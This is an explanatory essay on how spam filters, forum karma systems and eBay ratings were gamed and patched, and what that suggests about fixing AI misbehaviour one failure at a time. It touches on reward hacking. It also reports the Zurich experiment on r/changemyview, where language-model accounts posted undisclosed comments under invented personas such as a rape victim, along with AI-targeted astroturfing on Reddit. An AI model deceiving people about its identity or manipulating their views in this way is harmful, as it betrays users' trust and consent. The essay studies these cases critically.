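# What moderation and reputation system arms races show about alignment by patching

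## What patching means and how to tell whether it worked

Websites that take contributions from strangers need to sort the good from the bad. Moderation systems remove or hide material. For example, an email provider diverts junk messages, and a discussion site deletes abusive comments. Reputation systems attach a score to a person or an item, such as a seller's star rating or a commenter's karma (a running total of other users' votes). People have gamed these systems for as long as they have existed, and operators have responded by repeatedly changing their rules and software. AI developers now work in much the same way. They release a language model, find that it misbehaves in some situation, and correct that misbehaviour. Repeated fixes of this kind might reduce abuse, hold it at a tolerable level, or shift it elsewhere.

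Spam filtering shows how a fix can become a new target. Web mail providers rely on users to correct the filter's mistakes by marking messages as "spam" or "not spam". Spammers began casting these votes themselves. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and described a "vote gaming attack", in which bots use hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam so that the machines sending it can operate for longer. Existing detection methods missed the attack, so the researchers built a new one based on clustering, which flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised.

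At least one spammer also seems to have used the votes as a legal argument. Virus Bulletin (2010), a computer security publication, reported that Microsoft was suing Boris Mizhen, who had settled an earlier suit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Microsoft's Hotmail service. An associate of Mizhen's replied that the new messages could not be spam, because many users had moved them out of their junk folders. Mizhen was suspected of having created those users for that purpose.

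A patch is a change that an operator makes to a working system in response to an observed failure or abuse. Gaming means raising one's score, reach or reward in a system without providing what the score is meant to measure. An exploit is a particular method of gaming, such as the false "not spam" vote. Alignment by patching is the strategy of making AI systems safe by finding their failures in testing or use and training or engineering each one away. The counterpart to gaming in AI training is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high training or test score without doing the intended task. The parallel with spam is loose because a spammer pays for every attempt and can go out of business, while a model that happens on a reward hack during training has no such financial limit.

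### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for why a good score stops working is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The everyday version is that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target.

In 2009, for example, New Zealand's government set a target for 95% of emergency patients to be discharged, admitted or transferred from the emergency department within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, combined the records of four hospitals with 68 staff interviews. All four hospitals improved their official figures, and staff at all four gamed them. They "stopped the clock" by recording patients as gone while they were still in the department, or moved them to short-stay units where the six-hour limit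 no longer applied.

The gaming left traces in the data. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should have a stay of exactly 360, but at one hospital the share peaked at 24%. Another hospital's performance on the target rose from 55.5% to 97.8% in three and a half years. By 2012, however, its records showed 24% of emergency patients leaving within 15 minutes. Family doctors had referred many of these patients, who went straight to the short-stay unit. That is legitimate medicine, but the patients never occupied the emergency department, and counting them made the 95% target much easier to reach.

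The target did benefit patients, and most of the improvement came in the first 18 months, before the gaming intensified. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that performance measures "wear out", and they advise adapting a measure that shows signs of wear after two or three years. They also blame the target's design, because nobody independently checked the recorded times. Goodhart's law is therefore better read as a claim that measures decay than as a claim that measurement is futile. How fast a measure decays, and how much work it takes to repair or replace, will vary between systems.

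The causes of the decay also vary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, uses four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. The regressional mechanism arises when the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will end up with some tall players who are poor at basketball. Ordinary statistical correction deals with this fairly well. The extremal mechanism arises when hard optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. It is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up. In the causal mechanism, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, because the measure never produced the goal. In the adversarial mechanism, an opponent with other aims manipulates the measure.

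Clock-stopping and false votes are adversarial, as is most of what happens to ratings and filters. The histories of ratings and filters are therefore good evidence about people who probe a language model for weaknesses, but weaker evidence about extremal failures, which can occur without anyone intending them.

### Outcomes, and what to count

A patch can have several results, and often has more than one at once. Elimination means that an exploit disappears and does not return. It does happen in neighbouring trades: door-to-door selling of the kind the Fuller Brush Company practised in the United States died out when fewer housewives were at home to answer the bell. (No one had patched anything. The conditions that made the method pay had gone.)

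Containment means that attempts continue but the harm reaching users stays low, which requires continued work. Displacement means the patch moves abuse to another method, target, channel or site. Writers on AI alignment worry about a similar problem, the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover.

Displacement is easier to allege than to demonstrate. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019), a survey of the field, dates the start of email spam to 1978, search engine spam to 1998, wiki spam to 2001, fake reviews to 2005 and social media bots to 2010. These dates are consistent with abuse moving from one medium to the next as defences improved, but also with spam simply growing, since email spam continued and each new medium brought its own audience worth reaching. Demonstrating displacement requires evidence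 that abuse fell where the patch applied and rose elsewhere soon after, preferably with the same people responsible.

Collateral damage is the harm a patch does to honest users, and it can accompany any of the other results. Much of it consists of false positives, which are legitimate items or people that a system treats as abusive. Even a low false positive rate can affect many people. The method that Ramachandran and colleagues built to catch vote-gaming accounts had a rate of only 0.17%, but at that rate it would flag 170,000 out of 100 million honest accounts.

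A system has converged when further rounds of patching and gaming change the level of harm very little. It can converge at a high level of harm, so convergence does not mean that patching succeeded. Whether a system has converged also depends on what one counts.

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. In December 2006 a *New York Times* headline announced that spam had doubled. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (Plice, Pavlov and Melville, 2009) compares the two statements and finds some merit in Gates's prediction, because filters had stayed ahead of spammers and the amount of spam in people's inboxes had remained tolerable. The arms race looks out of control if we count attempts, but contained if we count the harm that reaches users.

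Attempts at abuse are fairly easy to count, but an attempt that nobody sees does little damage beyond the bandwidth it uses, and the count goes up when detection improves. The harm that reaches users matters most, but it is the hardest to observe because it comes from content the filter failed to recognise.

A third measure is how much money or effort an attack takes. If landing one fake review takes ten times as much as it did five years earlier, the defence has made progress, even if the number of fake reviews has not changed. The defender's labour also counts, though users who see little spam may not notice it. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly a hundred dollars of cost for each dollar of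 revenue, and Rao and Reiley add that the cost would be much higher without firms' private spending on anti-spam technology. Containment may well be worth paying for, but it is an ongoing expense, and the harm would return if the spending stopped.

### A spammer's accounts

A little arithmetic shows how these counts can move in opposite directions. The figures below are an illustration with round numbers; researchers have since measured real volumes and payments, and those differ. Let *V* be the number of messages a spammer sends, *p* the share that passes the filter, *c* the number of sales per delivered message, *m* the profit on a sale before sending costs, and *k* the cost of sending one message. Then

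profit = *V*(*pcm* − *k*).

The spammer breaks even when *p* = *k*/(*cm*). Suppose one delivered message in 100,000 leads to a sale, a sale brings in $50, and sending a message costs $0.00001, or $10 per million. A delivered message is then worth $0.0005 on average, and the break-even point is *p* = 2%. If the filter stops more than 98% of the spam, the spammer loses money at any volume.

| Share passing the filter | Sending cost per million | Messages sent | Messages delivered | Profit |
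|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 1 million | 100,000 | $40 |
| 3% | $10 | 1 million | 30,000 | $5 |
| 3% | $10 | 8 million | 240,000 | $40 |
| 1% | $10 | 1 million | 10,000 | −$5 |
| 1% | $1 | 1 million | 10,000 | $4 |

If a spam filter lets 10% of messages through, a spammer might make a profit of $40 on every million sent. If the provider improves the filter so that only 3% get through, the profit on a million falls to $5, and the spammer must send eight million to make the same $40. The spammer's sending bill rises from $10 to $80, but delivered spam also rises, from 100,000 messages to 240,000. By most measures, the better filter looks like a failure. But another improvement of similar size, to 1%, makes the spammer lose $5 on every million, so sending more only increases the loss.

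So a better filter can first raise the volume of abuse and later end it. An observer who stopped measuring at 3% would draw the wrong conclusion, and couldn't tell from the volume figures alone how near the break-even point was.

The gain is not permanent either. Suppose sending becomes ten times cheaper, perhaps because the spammer switched to hijacked computers. Break-even falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the filter that had made spamming unprofitable at 1% now leaves a profit of $4 per million, even though it is exactly as accurate as before. This is arguably the more important lesson, since a defender controls the filter's accuracy but usually has little control over what an attempt costs.

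The illustration makes the questionable assumption that the spammer wants a fixed income. Many people would find other work after an 87% pay cut. Plice, Pavlov and Melville reach a similar result without that assumption. They treat the attention of email users as a common resource, like a fishery, which spammers deplete together. A filter blocks every spammer's messages, so the few that get through arrive in an uncluttered inbox and are more likely to produce a sale. In the terms used above, *c* rises as *p* falls. If *c* doubled, the break-even point would drop from 2% to 1%, and new spammers would enter until the extra profit was gone. The three researchers conclude that no amount of spending on better filters will be enough.

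That seems too strong. Even in an empty inbox, there is a limit to how often people buy from spam, so as long as sending costs anything, a good enough filter must make it unprofitable. Their argument does show that the filter quality needed can rise as the defender's filter improves, perhaps beyond what the defender can afford. They propose another approach, in which providers could set up large numbers of robotic mailboxes realistic enough to fool spammers. This would lower the sales per delivered message and force spammers to spend money telling real customers from fake ones. A defender can attack any of the four quantities in the brackets, and filtering changes only *p*.

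### Which records can be compared

Five kinds of online system have been through enough rounds of patching to be informative: karma on discussion sites, ratings in marketplaces, spam filters, Wikipedia's rules and bots, and the recommender systems and moderation of large social platforms. Language models are a sixth, but companies have been correcting them in public only since 2022.

They have more in common than their purposes suggest. Ferrara defines digital spam as an attempt to manipulate a system of people and technology by injecting unwanted content, to steer either to the spammer's advantage. This covers most of the abuse. In each of the older cases, nearly anyone can take part, a score or filter determines what others see, somebody gains by fooling it, and the operator can change the rules after seeing what happened. The same questions therefore apply to each: what the patch was,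 what the abusers did next, and which of the four counts changed. Formal models of adaptation, developed from 2004 onwards, are based on the same structure.

Much more evidence is public for some systems than for others, though. Ferrara suspects that much of the best work on email filtering is secret, partly because spammers would exploit anything a provider revealed, and partly because large providers' detection is already nearly perfect and commercially valuable. By contrast, anyone can read Wikipedia's edit histories and policy debates.

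## Karma on discussion sites, 1997 to today

Slashdot, a technology news site, ran one of the first large systems in which readers scored each other's comments, and its staff wrote down their reasons for most of the rules. Rob Malda and Jeff Bates registered the site's address in September 1997. *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) traces what followed. At first, each story had a plain list of comments, and anyone could post under any name, including Malda's. Some people ran scripts that flooded discussions with junk, which regulars called "crapflooding". In January 1998 Malda pleaded with readers to behave and warned that the alternative was to remove the comments altogether. Slashdot added user accounts that summer, largely to defend against spam, and they made it possible to record each person's conduct.

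### From staff deletion to mass moderation

*Slashdot Moderation* (Malda, writing as CmdrTaco, 1999) describes four stages of moderation on the site. At first the staff deleted annoying comments themselves, but the site grew too large for them to keep up. In September 1998 Malda invited about 25 readers to add points to good comments and subtract points from bad ones. In March 1999 he added 400 more, choosing people whose own comments the first group had rated highly. Days later Slashdot announced that about 15 of them had lost their powers for abuse, and the number soon reached several dozen. By September 1999 almost any regular reader could become a moderator for a few days at a time, rather like jury duty.

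Losing several dozen of 400 moderators is a high failure rate for a group selected on merit. People who wrote good comments evidently did not always treat other people's comments fairly. Malda had been able to monitor 25 moderators but not 400, so the later rules limited the harm any one moderator could do by cutting the allowance from hundreds of points to dozens, and finally to five.

| Rule | Abuse it answered |
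|---|---|
| Five points per turn | One hostile moderator wrecking a whole discussion |
| Points expire after three days | Saving points for a story on which the moderator wants to push an opinion |
| No moderating in a discussion where one posts | Judging an argument while taking part in it |
| No moderating by the newest few thousand accounts | Opening accounts just to obtain moderator powers |
| No moderating by accounts with negative karma | Spam accounts gaining influence |
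| No refund of spent points | Recycling the same points indefinitely |

The last rule shows how one patch can create the need for another. Moderators could not post in a discussion they had moderated, so some asked to get their points back if they later decided to post. Slashdot refused, and explained why in its FAQ with a character called Naughty Bob. With refunds, Bob could use five points in a discussion, wait two days until everyone had left, post a comment there to get the points back, and start again, which would give him permanent moderator powers.

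The rules also limited good moderators, who complained that five points were too few for the number of comments. Malda accepted this, preferring a hundred unrated comments to a hundred rated badly by "some jerk with an axe to grind". He also limited scores to a range of −1 to 5, so that a few later votes could raise a comment that someone had unfairly marked down. Slashdot deleted almost nothing. Readers chose a minimum score and saw only the comments at or above it.

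### Rating the ratings

In September 1999 Slashdot added metamoderation, in which readers judge moderators' ratings of comments. The software shows a logged-in reader a random selection of past moderations, each with the original comment and the moderator's label, such as "Insightful" or "Troll". The reader marks each moderation fair or unfair. These verdicts affect the moderator's karma, and therefore their chance of moderating again. Metamoderation needed patches too. According to Stevenson, one of them made the software ignore metamoderators who leaned too far in one direction, for example by calling everything unfair.

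*Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) gives good evidence of how well this system worked. It analysed two months of logs from the summer of 2003, covering 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 metamoderations. More than 24,000 people moderated, and the paid staff did only 2.4% of the work. Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the moderations they judged. Only 453 moderators, about 2% of the pool, drew disagreement more often than agreement.

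So persistent rogue moderators were rare. This is weaker evidence that the scores were right, because metamoderators belonged to the same community as the moderators and could see each moderator's label before judging it. They would have accepted as fair a prejudice that most regulars shared. They also agreed with only 77% of negative moderations, where mistakes did the most damage, compared with 94% of positive ones. About a fifth of all moderations were negative, so if metamoderators sampled moderations evenly, there were roughly 14,000 disputed markdowns in two months.

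Most unfair moderations were not reversed. When at least two thirds of metamoderators called a negative moderation unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time. For unfair positive moderations, the figure was 34%. Metamoderation penalized the moderator but didn't change the comment's score, so a correction depended on another moderator with points to spare finding the comment. Low scores hid comments from many readers, including moderators, so the comments that most needed correction were the least likely to be found. Moderators reversed 25% of unfair markdowns on comments at −1, compared with 57% on comments at 4.

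Good comments were also slow to earn high scores. Half the comments on a typical story arrived within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that. By then, much of the audience had presumably moved on. Moderators acted faster on bad comments, and half of those they lowered to 0 or −1 reached that score within 28 minutes.

Lampe and Resnick describe a trade-off between scoring comments quickly and limiting any one moderator's influence. A comment needed two to five positive votes to reach +4, which protected readers from a single biased moderator but took time. Giving early votes more weight would speed up scoring but give the first voters more power. Lampe and Resnick thought a better design could ease the trade-off somewhat, for instance by showing moderators new or hidden comments that few others had assessed.

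### Karma as a game

Karma on Slashdot did little beyond making its holder eligible to moderate and, with enough of it, adding a bonus point to each new comment. People collected it anyway, and were known on the site as "karma whores". In *CowboyNeal Speaks*, a February 2001 Slashdot interview, staff member Jonathan Pater said that the site had capped karma at 50 and that he didn't understand the fuss. One reader replied that the cap had removed the incentive to collect more. Another answered that karma was a game whatever the staff intended, and that the staff's annoyance made it more fun.

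The cap addressed an exploit in which someone with an enormous total could post rubbish and absorb any number of negative votes. In July 2002 Slashdot replaced the number with a word, on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent". By June 2003 it had also stopped awarding karma for comments that moderators labelled "Funny", because jokes were an easy way to earn votes and Malda wanted to reward information. These patches changed what karma measured and how visible it was, which answers Goodhart's law more directly than catching the people who exploit karma.

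The score was still easy to raise. TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes a blogger's attempt to game Slashdot after one carefully written comment went unnoticed. The blogger revived an unused account from 1998, because low user numbers seemed to attract votes, and paid $5 for a subscription that showed stories a few minutes early, which left time to draft one of the first comments. The quickest method was to search Google for a few relevant links and post them. Six of seven test comments reached +5, the seventh reached +4, and the account went from neutral to excellent karma in 48 hours.

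This is one person's anecdote, with no control group, and some of those comments may have deserved their scores. But early comments do have an advantage. In the 2003 logs, moderators had rated 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion and 7% in the last fifth. Lampe and Resnick still found a large gap after allowing for comment length and the author's karma. The blogger broke none of the rules in the table above, so those rules don't address this advantage.

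### Vote rings, mass downvoting and hidden scores

The blogger was responding to changes at Hacker News, a technology forum that the investor Paul Graham started in 2007. Reddit, which hosts thousands of separate communities called subreddits, had opened in 2005, and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, followed in 2009. All three dropped Slashdot's limits on voting, so members did not have to wait for a turn or ration five points (although Hacker News reserves downvotes for people with enough karma). This produced far more votes sooner, which eased the delays that Slashdot suffered from, but it also reopened abuses that the limits had kept small.

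LessWrong had the clearest case of mass downvoting. In 2014 its moderators banned a user who had been downvoting the past comments of people he disagreed with in bulk. On Slashdot he would have run out of points after five comments. He evaded the ban by returning under new names. Exploiting easily created identities is known as a Sybil attack, and it did more damage in marketplaces. Around the start of 2017 LessWrong switched off downvoting for everyone, which stopped the harassment but also deprived honest members of a way to mark bad comments.

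After its relaunch later that year, LessWrong restored downvotes and gave more weight to votes from members with more karma. Votes from a new account now count for little, so creating dozens of accounts is less useful. But established members also have more say over what others read, which is close to the "old boys club" that the blogger complained of at Slashdot.

In a vote ring, a group of people, or one person with several accounts, votes up the same posts. A ring can be small, because a handful of votes in the first few minutes can decide whether a post reaches the front page. Even one of Reddit's most popular contributors did this. The site banned him, a biologist, in 2014 for using five extra accounts to vote up his own posts and vote down competing ones.

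Hacker News forbids people to ask for votes and runs software that discounts apparently coordinated votes. Reddit has long displayed slightly inaccurate vote totals so that bot owners cannot tell whether their bots' votes count. Both defences depend on secrecy, which denies attackers the feedback they need to improve an exploit but also prevents honest users from checking the defences. Outsiders have no figures comparable with those for Slashdot.

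The sites hid scores from voters for a different reason. People tend to follow earlier votes, so one early vote can lead to many more like it. Lampe and Resnick suggested in 2004 that if moderators were copying each other in this way, the only remedy would be to hide earlier ratings from them. Hacker News stopped showing the points on other people's comments in 2011, and Reddit let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a time in 2013. Hiding scores removes the cue that voters follow, but it also removes a guide to which comments are worth reading.

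### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

All these defences rely on spotting odd patterns of voting or posting, so they are less effective against an account that earns its karma by writing comments people like. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit of nearly four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

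The researchers set out their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account published the winner after a delay that averaged about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. The software assigned posts at random to three versions:

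- The generic version saw only the post.
- The personalised version also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's posting history.
- The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. Curiously, the model trained to imitate winning comments did worst of the three AI approaches. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma, and the researchers reported that no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments.

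The headline rates probably overstate how well the AI comments did. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that the posters later deleted, leaving 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives overall totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or just under 8%, which is still more than double the human rate.

The accounts also made false claims about who was writing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. The model claimed an identity for itself in 43% of them, and in 67% it either did that or appealed to the identity of others. Personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The models could invent a relevant life story for every argument, which an honest commenter cannot do, so the experiment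 does not show how persuasive they would have been without deception.

The experiment came to light because the researchers told the subreddit's moderators about it in March 2025. The moderators told the public on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI comments but argued that the question was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that the team had manipulated people without their consent. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. These sanctions may deter other academics, but they would not deter an anonymous marketer.

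### When votes became worth buying

When software alone could enforce a rule, patching eliminated the exploit. Nobody on Slashdot can reuse spent points or build up enough karma to be immune from downvotes. Slashdot only contained other abuses. Floods of junk continued, but an editor with unlimited points could bury one in seconds. People still raced to post the first comment, but moderators usually marked down these "First Post" comments almost at once. Biased moderators also kept appearing, but they were few and had only five points each. Containing these abuses took the unpaid work of thousands of people, and it succeeded against opponents who mostly wanted attention or a higher karma score.

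Reddit now faces opponents who want money. Its threads are among the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so a recommendation planted there may reach people who never visit the site. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that sellers of peptides had been spamming a subreddit for "biohackers" for this purpose. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a price of two cents per upvote and estimates that 40 cents' worth is enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

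In the spammer's calculation from the previous section, this raises *m*, the profit on each sale. With votes at 40 cents a post, a seller who makes $20 on a sale covers their cost if one planted post in fifty leads to a purchase (old accounts and the labour of writing cost extra). Attacks that made no sense when karma brought only status can now be profitable, even if Reddit's defences are no worse than before. The change came from AI companies' choice of sources, which Reddit does not control.

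It is hard to say how much of Reddit is already affected. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh examined 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, 11.3% of brand mentions came from the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most often, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the share was 31%, compared with an expected 8%. But those accounts were as old and as varied in their interests as accounts in a comparison group, and an enthusiast with a favourite knife would produce the same pattern as a paid promoter.

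*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) offers some reassurance. Across 223,775 comments, machine-written text grew no faster in communities where people seek information than in others. One detector showed a relative fall of 5.7%, though it could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's output in comments. This comparison would also miss a rise that affected both groups equally, or a small number of well-placed advertisements.

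Reddit has responded with its own AI. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day and has cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. The second figure is more useful because the first only counts attempts. Reddit also asks some accounts to prove that a person is behind them, but only when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown. No user on r/changemyview had voiced such a suspicion.

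Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, expects the tactic to stop working soon. The precedent is Penguin, a 2012 Google search update that penalised sites for buying links to raise their ranking. If AI companies similarly gave less weight to posts that look planted, they would lower the value of a bought upvote in a way Reddit cannot. But they would also have to tell planted recommendations from sincere ones, which is the problem Reddit has now.

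## Ratings in online marketplaces, 1996 to today

Marketplace ratings have been worth money from the start. A buyer on the auction site eBay usually pays a stranger and then waits for delivery, so the seller's record is often the best sign that the goods will arrive as described. eBay introduced ratings in February 1996, a few months after its first auction, and kept changing the rules for the next twelve years.

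### eBay's rules and the problem of retaliation

At first any eBay user could rate any other as positive, neutral or negative, even if the two had never traded. This let people praise their friends and attack their rivals. From February 2000 eBay accepted new ratings only from the buyer and seller in a particular sale, so anyone who wanted to leave a false rating had to at least stage a purchase. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) attributes eBay's repeated rule changes to disputes about biased ratings.

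| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Any user can rate any other | Strangers could not judge each other |
| February 2000 | Only the two parties to a sale can rate each other | Ratings from people who had never traded |
| 2004 | The two parties can agree to withdraw their ratings | Bad ratings that outlived a settled dispute |
| May 2007 | Buyers can add anonymous star ratings of sellers | Buyers' fear of retaliation |
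| May 2008 | Sellers can give buyers only positive ratings | Continuing retaliation |

Tying ratings to sales stopped outsiders from leaving them, but it didn't protect buyers from retaliation by sellers. Ratings appeared as soon as they were submitted, so a seller could wait for the buyer to go first and answer any criticism with a negative rating. Buyers had reasons to care about their own scores. Many also sold on eBay, which combined the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller, and sellers could refuse buyers with poor records.

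In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found that sellers gave buyers a negative or neutral rating 37% of the time after receiving one themselves, but only 0.04% of the time after receiving a positive rating. Most of the sellers who responded this way seem to have had no complaint until the buyer made one, because sellers who rated first gave a negative or neutral rating only 1.2% of the time. Sales that went badly for both sides could still explain some of the difference.

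Some buyers left no rating, and others waited until the end of the rating period, when the seller was less likely to respond. In January 2008 eBay announced that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did, and that the figure had risen sharply in a few years.

Even so, retaliation was rare. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels examined 700,000 transactions and found it in fewer than 1.2% of those in which both parties left ratings. This count understates the problem, because a seller with a credible threat seldom has to act on it. *Engineering Trust* cites an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of eBay purchases, whereas fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings on the American and German sites expressed any dissatisfaction.

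eBay's 2004 withdrawal rule gave sellers another reason to retaliate. A negative rating could be removed if both parties agreed, so a seller who received one could post one in return and offer to withdraw both. A 2007 advice column recommended this. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, checked whether it worked, using 573,567 transactions from June 2007. Sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had not responded. The retaliators' requests succeeded no more often than the others', perhaps because angry buyers refused to bargain. eBay abolished mutual withdrawal in 2008.

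### A laboratory test of two remedies

Before the 2007 change, eBay had two proposals to choose from. Blind ratings would stay secret until both parties had submitted one or the deadline had passed. Detailed seller ratings would leave the public ratings unchanged and add anonymous one-to-five-star scores that only buyers could give.

Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, compared the two in Cologne in April 2007, with 192 students as traders. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for one seller's item. Each buyer knew what a perfect item would be worth to them, a value *v* between 100 and 300 units of experimental money. The winner paid a price *p*, and the seller then chose the item's quality *q*, anywhere from 0 to 1. The payoffs were

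buyer: *qv* − *p*  seller: *p* − 100*q*.

Once the price was fixed, the seller earned most by delivering nothing. A selfish seller had a reason to deliver quality only because ratings could lead to better prices in later rounds.

Under eBay's existing rules, the students realised 47% of the possible gains from trade. Detailed seller ratings increased the gains by 27%. Blind ratings increased them by 16%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Blind ratings also made people less likely to leave a rating, since neither side could prompt the other by going first. The share of buyers who left one fell from about 80% to 68%, and the share of sellers from 60% to 34%.

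The scores also became more informative. Under the old rules, a seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality, compared with 80% under either new design. But the software collected every payment automatically, so buyers couldn't cheat. This meant the experiment couldn't test how honest sellers would fare against dishonest buyers, which later became sellers' main complaint.

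eBay had begun piloting detailed ratings in smaller markets in March 2007 and introduced them worldwide in May. Anonymity protected buyers well. When a buyer gave one star anonymously but a positive rating in public, the seller retaliated in 0.4% of cases, compared with 47% when the public rating was negative. However, about 15% of buyers who gave the lowest star rating still gave a positive public one. The old score remained distorted, and it was still the more prominent of the two.

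### What happened after May 2008

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. Klein and colleagues measured the effect by following about 15,000 sellers from July 2006 to July 2009, with 3,000 from each of five categories, including laptops, trading cards and model trains. The change applied only to public ratings. Buyers had been able to give anonymous stars without fear of retaliation since 2007, so the researchers could use the stars to tell whether service had improved or buyers had just become more willing to criticise.

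The average star rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Sellers' scores were so close together that this equalled a move from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had started below the median improved by 0.09 stars and those above it by 0.03. The share of positive public ratings for sellers dropped by about 0.7 percentage points right after the change and then recovered. One simple explanation is that buyers first reported the bad service they had been tolerating, and sellers then improved it.

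Sellers did not leave in greater numbers. About 1% of them became inactive each month, before and after the change. Klein and colleagues conclude that even poor sellers found it cheaper to behave better than to quit. They point to a sample of 470 earlier complaints, of which 43% concerned poor communication and 12% slow shipping. (Another 38% said that no item had arrived, which may be harder to put right.)

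Hui and colleagues dispute this conclusion. Using eBay's records for electronics, they found that negative and neutral ratings fell by half, low star ratings by 19% and formal disputes by 17%. The fall in disputes is useful evidence because it does not depend on how generously people rate. But they attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers losing business or leaving, and the rest to better behaviour.

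The studies disagree partly because they sampled different sellers. Klein and colleagues chose theirs a year before the change, and sellers who last that long are less likely to quit than newer ones. The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as leaving. Hui and colleagues include sellers whose sales merely shrink, since many who give up trading professionally come back occasionally to sell an old phone. When they applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, weak sellers' loss of business still accounted for 48% to 58% of the improvement.

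The ranges are wide because the effects of better behaviour and shifting market shares multiply each other, so no single way of dividing the credit between them is correct. An example from Hui and colleagues shows this. Suppose a careless seller disappoints 10% of buyers and has 40% of the market, while a careful seller disappoints 5% and has 60%. Together they disappoint 7% of buyers. After a reform, the careless seller behaves as before but keeps only 20% of the market, while the careful seller disappoints 1% and has 80%. The total falls to 2.8%. If we change behaviour first, then market shares, better behaviour explains 57% of the fall. If we change the shares first, it explains 76%.

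The distinction matters little for buyers, who met fewer bad sellers either way. It is less certain that the reform caused the improvement, because neither study had a comparable market without it. eBay changed other rules in the same period, including the time allowed for leaving ratings, and Hui and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other causes. The reform is still the most likely explanation, because the improvement came quickly after a year in which star ratings had barely moved.

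### Why the change lasted, and what sellers disliked

The 2008 patch ended retaliation by negative rating because eBay's software no longer let sellers give one, much as Slashdot's software doesn't let anyone reuse spent moderation points. eBay did not need to detect retaliation or judge motives. The change lost little information because buyers generally pay first, so a bad seller can do more damage than a bad buyer. When Bolton and colleagues surveyed marketplaces in 2015, eBay's ratings were still essentially one-sided.

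Large sellers publicly opposed the change, which took away their means of warning each other about buyers who did not pay or who made false complaints. Some sellers also said that buyers could now demand extras by threatening a negative rating. If so, the change displaced the threat from sellers to buyers. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and sellers had also complained of such threats before 2008.

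eBay responded with smaller patches. It stopped buyers from leaving a negative rating for certain sellers in the first three days after a sale. It also allowed sellers to ask buyers to revise their ratings, but only five times for every thousand ratings received. This restored some of what mutual withdrawal had offered to parties who settled a dispute, while limiting how often a seller could press for it.

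Buyers also rated a smaller share of electronics purchases, 62% compared with 68% before. Sellers had encouraged buyers to rate by promising a positive rating in return, but this promise gave buyers less reason to rate once every rating of a buyer was positive.

### New names and multiple identities

Even a fair rating system does little to deter a seller who can abandon a bad record and open a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people meet a succession of strangers and decide each time whether to cooperate or cheat. Others can punish a cheat indefinitely if names are permanent, but when new names are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer. Cheating is then the better strategy unless people treat newcomers worse than those with good records.

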